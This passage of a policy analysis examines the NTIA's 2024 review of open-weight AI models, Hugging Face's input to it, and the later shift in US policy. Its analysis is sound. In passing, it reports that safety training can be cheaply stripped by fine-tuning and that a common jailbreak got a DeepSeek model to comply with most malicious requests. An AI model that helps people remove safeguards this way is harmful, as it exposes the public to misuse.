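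This is good evidence for Hugging Face's view that developers should start with the data, but it is limited. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised processors, a modest effort for a government or well-funded group. Withers had worried about states with their own private data, and the experiment provides little evidence about them. The models were also small and deliberately not competitive with the best of their size. A much larger model might be able to work out some of the missing facts from the other biology it had learned.

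Filtering also failed when the researchers supplied the missing information, because the filtered models could make good use of a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Adding the rival safeguard helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that someone who can search for a document can also read it without a model's help, but a novice may need the model to explain what the document means.

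Filtering training data works better against some harms than others. A developer can try to remove specialist knowledge that appears in relatively few documents. Preventing sexual images of a particular person is much harder, because the abuser can supply the photographs. Leaving out material with both good and bad uses also makes the model less useful to legitimate scientists. A closed provider could give trusted users that material separately, but an open developer cannot check who is using the model.

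### Can platforms contain harmful models?

GitHub argued in its comment, which the NTIA quoted, that publishing something online does not make it widely available. It said that for most files "the default state is obscurity", and that people find a model because platforms help it spread.

Removing a model from a popular site deters inexperienced users more than experienced ones. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally too late to stop the spread of image generators, some of which could already run on a phone or laptop, but they considered it feasible and warranted to crack down on versions tailored to make sexual images of other people. Those versions spare users the work of fine-tuning. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate may give up if no ready-made model is easy to find, whereas an experienced user can fine-tune a model themselves.

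Hugging Face told the NTIA that it had acted against GPT-4chan and against models trained to reproduce people's voices or likenesses without their consent. It acknowledged that removals are harder when people share files directly with each other.

A ban on models built for abuse also doesn't cover general tools that are good at it. The image editors that AI Forensics tested on Hugging Face were a problem because of what they would do when asked. A platform can discover this only by testing the models, not by reading their descriptions or waiting for complaints. Testing every upload would be expensive, but a host could start with popular image editors and models that name a real person.

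Social media companies and other websites can also remove the images. Kapoor and colleagues described a nonprofit, Stop NCII, that coordinates takedowns across platforms. Takedowns can help victims whether the abuser used an open or a closed model. They work less well on small anonymous sites and in encrypted chats, where there may be no one checking what people share.

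## What the NTIA concluded and what US policy did next

The NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024, four months after comments closed. It advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them for now. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out a future need for them.

NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) was more favorable to open models than the report it publicized. It presented the recommendations as support for making key components of powerful models widely available. In the report, the agency also described in some detail how the government might later keep certain models from the public.

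### Restrict, monitor or promote

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* lists three options: restricting the availability of weights, continuously evaluating models while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness.

The government could restrict open models by banning the publication of certain weights, controlling their export, requiring licences for companies that receive them, or making staged release compulsory. The NTIA thought such measures might keep models trained on biological data away from would-be attackers and slow down rival states. But they would hinder safety research, might drive investment abroad, and would achieve little if developers in other countries kept publishing comparable models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for software code. The agency suggested that a restriction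 based on what a model does, such as evading human control, would face fewer legal challenges than one based on expression.

At the other extreme, the government could leave developers alone or help them, for example with subsidies and purchasing rules. This would burden developers least. The NTIA objected that it would limit the government's ability to understand the risks, and that anyone from a foreign state to an amateur could get a model capable of creating new biological or cyber threats.

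Monitoring would let researchers and businesses keep using open weights while the government hired experts and learned more. But it would cost money, and companies might have to disclose sensitive information. More fundamentally, the NTIA admitted that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, so the recommendation was partly a request to build that capacity.

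The agency also drew on the promotion option by suggesting subsidies for open models. It singled out the National AI Research Resource, a programme to give researchers computing power and data. The government's planners had requested $2.6 billion for the programme over six years, while the NTIA estimated that Meta would spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024 alone.

The case against immediate restrictions relied heavily on what models could do at the time. The NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, helped people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than the internet already did. It considered the added cyber risk unclear. OpenAI had told the agency that keeping its weights private helped it disrupt state-linked hackers, but the agency pointed out that the hackers had chosen closed models even though open ones were available.

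The NTIA accepted that people could remove a model's safeguards. It cited researchers who had stripped the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. In its view, the safeguards mattered less if the underlying model contained no dangerous information beyond what a search engine would reveal. That position was reasonable in mid-2024, but it soon became harder to defend, once leading developers could no longer rule out that their models would help someone build a biological weapon.

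The report has almost nothing on models escaping human control, although the executive order had named this as a danger. In an endnote, the NTIA explained that AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own, so it could not discuss the subject in any depth.

### The marginal-risk test and its hardest case

Fake sexual images of real people are a good case for trying out the NTIA's strict marginal-risk test, which compares open weights with closed models, with other technology and smaller models, and with weights that are already public. The harm was already happening, and Hugging Face had ranked it as the most pressing risk. Open weights seem riskier here than closed models or photo-editing software, although the NTIA noted that the fake images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model.

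But the images don't meet the test's other criteria. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people used to make them, has 860 million parameters, far below the report's cut-off of 10 billion. The NTIA knew of no open text-to-image model above that size. The existing models were also already in circulation, so restricting future models could prevent only whatever additional harm they would make possible.

The NTIA nevertheless concluded that open models increased the marginal risk of such images, and of sexual images of children. That part of the report used Kapoor and colleagues' looser definition of marginal risk, which compares open models only with closed models and earlier technology. The NTIA acknowledged that it was extrapolating from models too small to fall within its remit.

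The conclusion seems to describe the harm accurately, but it doesn't fit the official test, so a president who followed the test strictly would disregard the best-documented harm in the report.

 

This supports Hugging Face's warning that a rule for very large models would miss the most worrying ones. The measures the NTIA mentioned for abusive images, such as better moderation by online platforms and support for victims, had little to do with model weights.

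Model size was a poor guide to risk in biology too. Evo, an open model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, has about seven billion parameters. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the NTIA that within a month of Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of viruses that infect humans. The NTIA responded that the discussion should include sufficiently capable biological tools of any size.

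### Collecting evidence before it is too late

Proof that a model's weights are dangerous may come only after their release. The NTIA therefore recommended that the government repeatedly collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it, using closed models as an early warning of risks from open models.

The NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence by funding research and encouraging audits, or requiring them where it had the authority. It especially wanted audits of closed models that were more capable than any open one, because open models would probably catch up. Officials would also keep a list of specific risks and, for each one, indicators to watch, thresholds that should prompt a decision, and possible responses.

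Evaluation would mean checking the indicators against the thresholds and measuring what the NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability appearing in leading closed models and appearing in open-weight ones. The government could then act only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It might restrict a model or take other measures, such as controlling dangerous materials or improving filters for fraudulent email.

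Commenters gave the NTIA very different estimates of how long open models take to match closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, based on benchmark scores. Unlearn.AI, a company that builds AI for clinical trials, estimated six months to a year. Stability AI calculated that open models took about 28 months to approach GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Withers warned that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the delay again. Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face declined to give a general figure.

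### Working through the decision grid

In an appendix, the NTIA showed how a threshold might work for the risk that AI lets more people build a weapon. Officials would ask how much training someone needs to build the weapon with a model's help, and how easily they could get the materials. The answers lead to a cell in a grid, where the numbers stand for possible responses:

- 0: do nothing;
- 1: restrict open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model;
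- 2: restrict access to specific materials;
- 3: put security controls on fine-tuning closed models through an API with certain types of data.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctoral degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
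| Specialist supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a model could guide someone with a relevant master's degree, and a specialist supplier sold the materials without legal restrictions. The grid's entry for this case is "1 or 2", so the government should consider restricting either that class of model or the materials. Requiring suppliers to track purchases would not change the entry, but licensing both buyers and sellers would move the case to the bottom row, where the recommendation is to do nothing.

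If a later model could guide an average person, the grid would leave only restrictions on models, even if the materials were heavily regulated. The example shows why the NTIA wanted to track more than the models themselves, because the same capability can call for different responses depending on what other obstacles an attacker faces.

However, neither axis of the grid records whether a closed model or a search engine would help just as much, although the NTIA expected experts to consider how much additional help a model gave. Option 1 also groups open weights with access to closed models, so an official cannot use the grid to tell when open weights alone are the problem. The agency offered the grid only as an illustration and left specialists to set the real thresholds.

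### How much came from Hugging Face

The NTIA cited Hugging Face's comment in eight of its 286 endnotes. They cover these points:

- people can share weights directly with one another (endnote 21);
- the delay between closed and open models varies (32);
- open systems help people find biases (152);
- openness involves more than weights (164);
- open models can run on cheaper hardware (181);
- sharing models helps researchers reproduce results (192);
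- risks depend on context (216);
- the main benefits of openness probably come from innovation and research (254).

All but two of these endnotes also cite other organisations. The one on sharing weights cites only Hugging Face's comment, and the one on degrees of openness cites the comment and Solaiman's earlier paper for the same company. The NTIA used the comment to balance those from others who had put numbers on the delay between closed and open models.

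In the passage closest to Hugging Face's main argument, the NTIA wrote that auditors need the weights for most useful testing of foundation models, although weights alone are not enough for more exhaustive tests. The passage doesn't cite Hugging Face's comment. Its endnotes cite the NTIA's earlier report on AI accountability, another commenter, a study of prejudice against dialects, and a security company's article about malicious models uploaded to Hugging Face.

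Hugging Face had cited the same dialect study. Both documents also draw on Kapoor and colleagues and on the Harvard working paper about the value of open-source software, so similar conclusions could have come from the same sources. Other commenters made similar arguments. Elsewhere in the report, the NTIA credited RAND, IBM and the Center for Democracy and Technology on the value of outside scrutiny. It named 17 commenters in support of analysing marginal risk, but not Hugging Face.

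The endnotes show that officials read the comment and found it useful for particular points, but not that it changed a recommendation. The evidence that Solaiman's paper influenced the NTIA is stronger, because the agency had already used the paper's idea of a gradient of openness when it wrote the consultation questions.

### Where the agency and the company differed

Both Hugging Face and the NTIA distrusted single numerical thresholds. The NTIA gave the example of Llama 3 8B, which beat Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks with about a ninth of the parameters. It listed ten factors to consider, including the training data, the range of tasks a model can perform and the number of people using it. But it still thought a number such as training compute could serve as a first filter for choosing models to study more closely.

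Hugging Face and the NTIA also wanted outsiders to examine models. Hugging Face had recommended starting with voluntary reporting, whereas the NTIA was willing to compel audits of some closed models. The NTIA also wanted independent researchers to have access to them. This might have done more to hold commercial developers to account, as Hugging Face wanted, than publishing a similar open model.

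Hugging Face and the NTIA differed most over what happens after release. Hugging Face wrote that a well-run platform can add warnings, steer users to safer models or remove a model, "drastically reducing availability". It added that a company may hesitate to withdraw a hosted model that it has built into a popular product. The NTIA stressed that a capability may be impossible to remove completely once it appears in an open model.

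The NTIA left open the option of restricting model weights and suggested that the government could require platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites or offer them only in select cases. Such a requirement could directly affect Hugging Face's business, but the company had taken no position when the consultation asked about safety standards for hosts.

### From monitoring to promotion

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, less than six months after the NTIA issued its recommendations. The revocation ended the instruction to collect mandatory reports from developers, which the NTIA had counted among the government's sources of evidence.

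In March 2025, Hugging Face told the new administration that open source and open science should be central to its AI strategy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, strongly supported open weights. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It cited their value to startups, research and organisations with sensitive data, and the possibility that American models might become global standards. The plan assigned the NTIA to bring people together to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models.

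The plan was much closer to the option of promoting open weights than to the one the NTIA chose, but it kept some monitoring. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, was to evaluate advanced models for national security risks and study Chinese ones. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models.

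The NTIA had wanted the government to gather this kind of evidence. CAISI's comparison of Chinese and American models helps a buyer choose between them, but a comparison of refusals is weak evidence of how much danger a model's release adds. Anyone with the weights of an American open model can also try to remove its safeguards.

The lag between the best closed models and comparable open ones also appears to have shortened. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a combined index of benchmark scores, it put the average lag at about three months. The two methods differ, so the change may be smaller than it looks. Even so, three months is very little time to test a closed model, agree that it is dangerous and restrict an open equivalent, given that the NTIA's consultation and report alone took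 five months.
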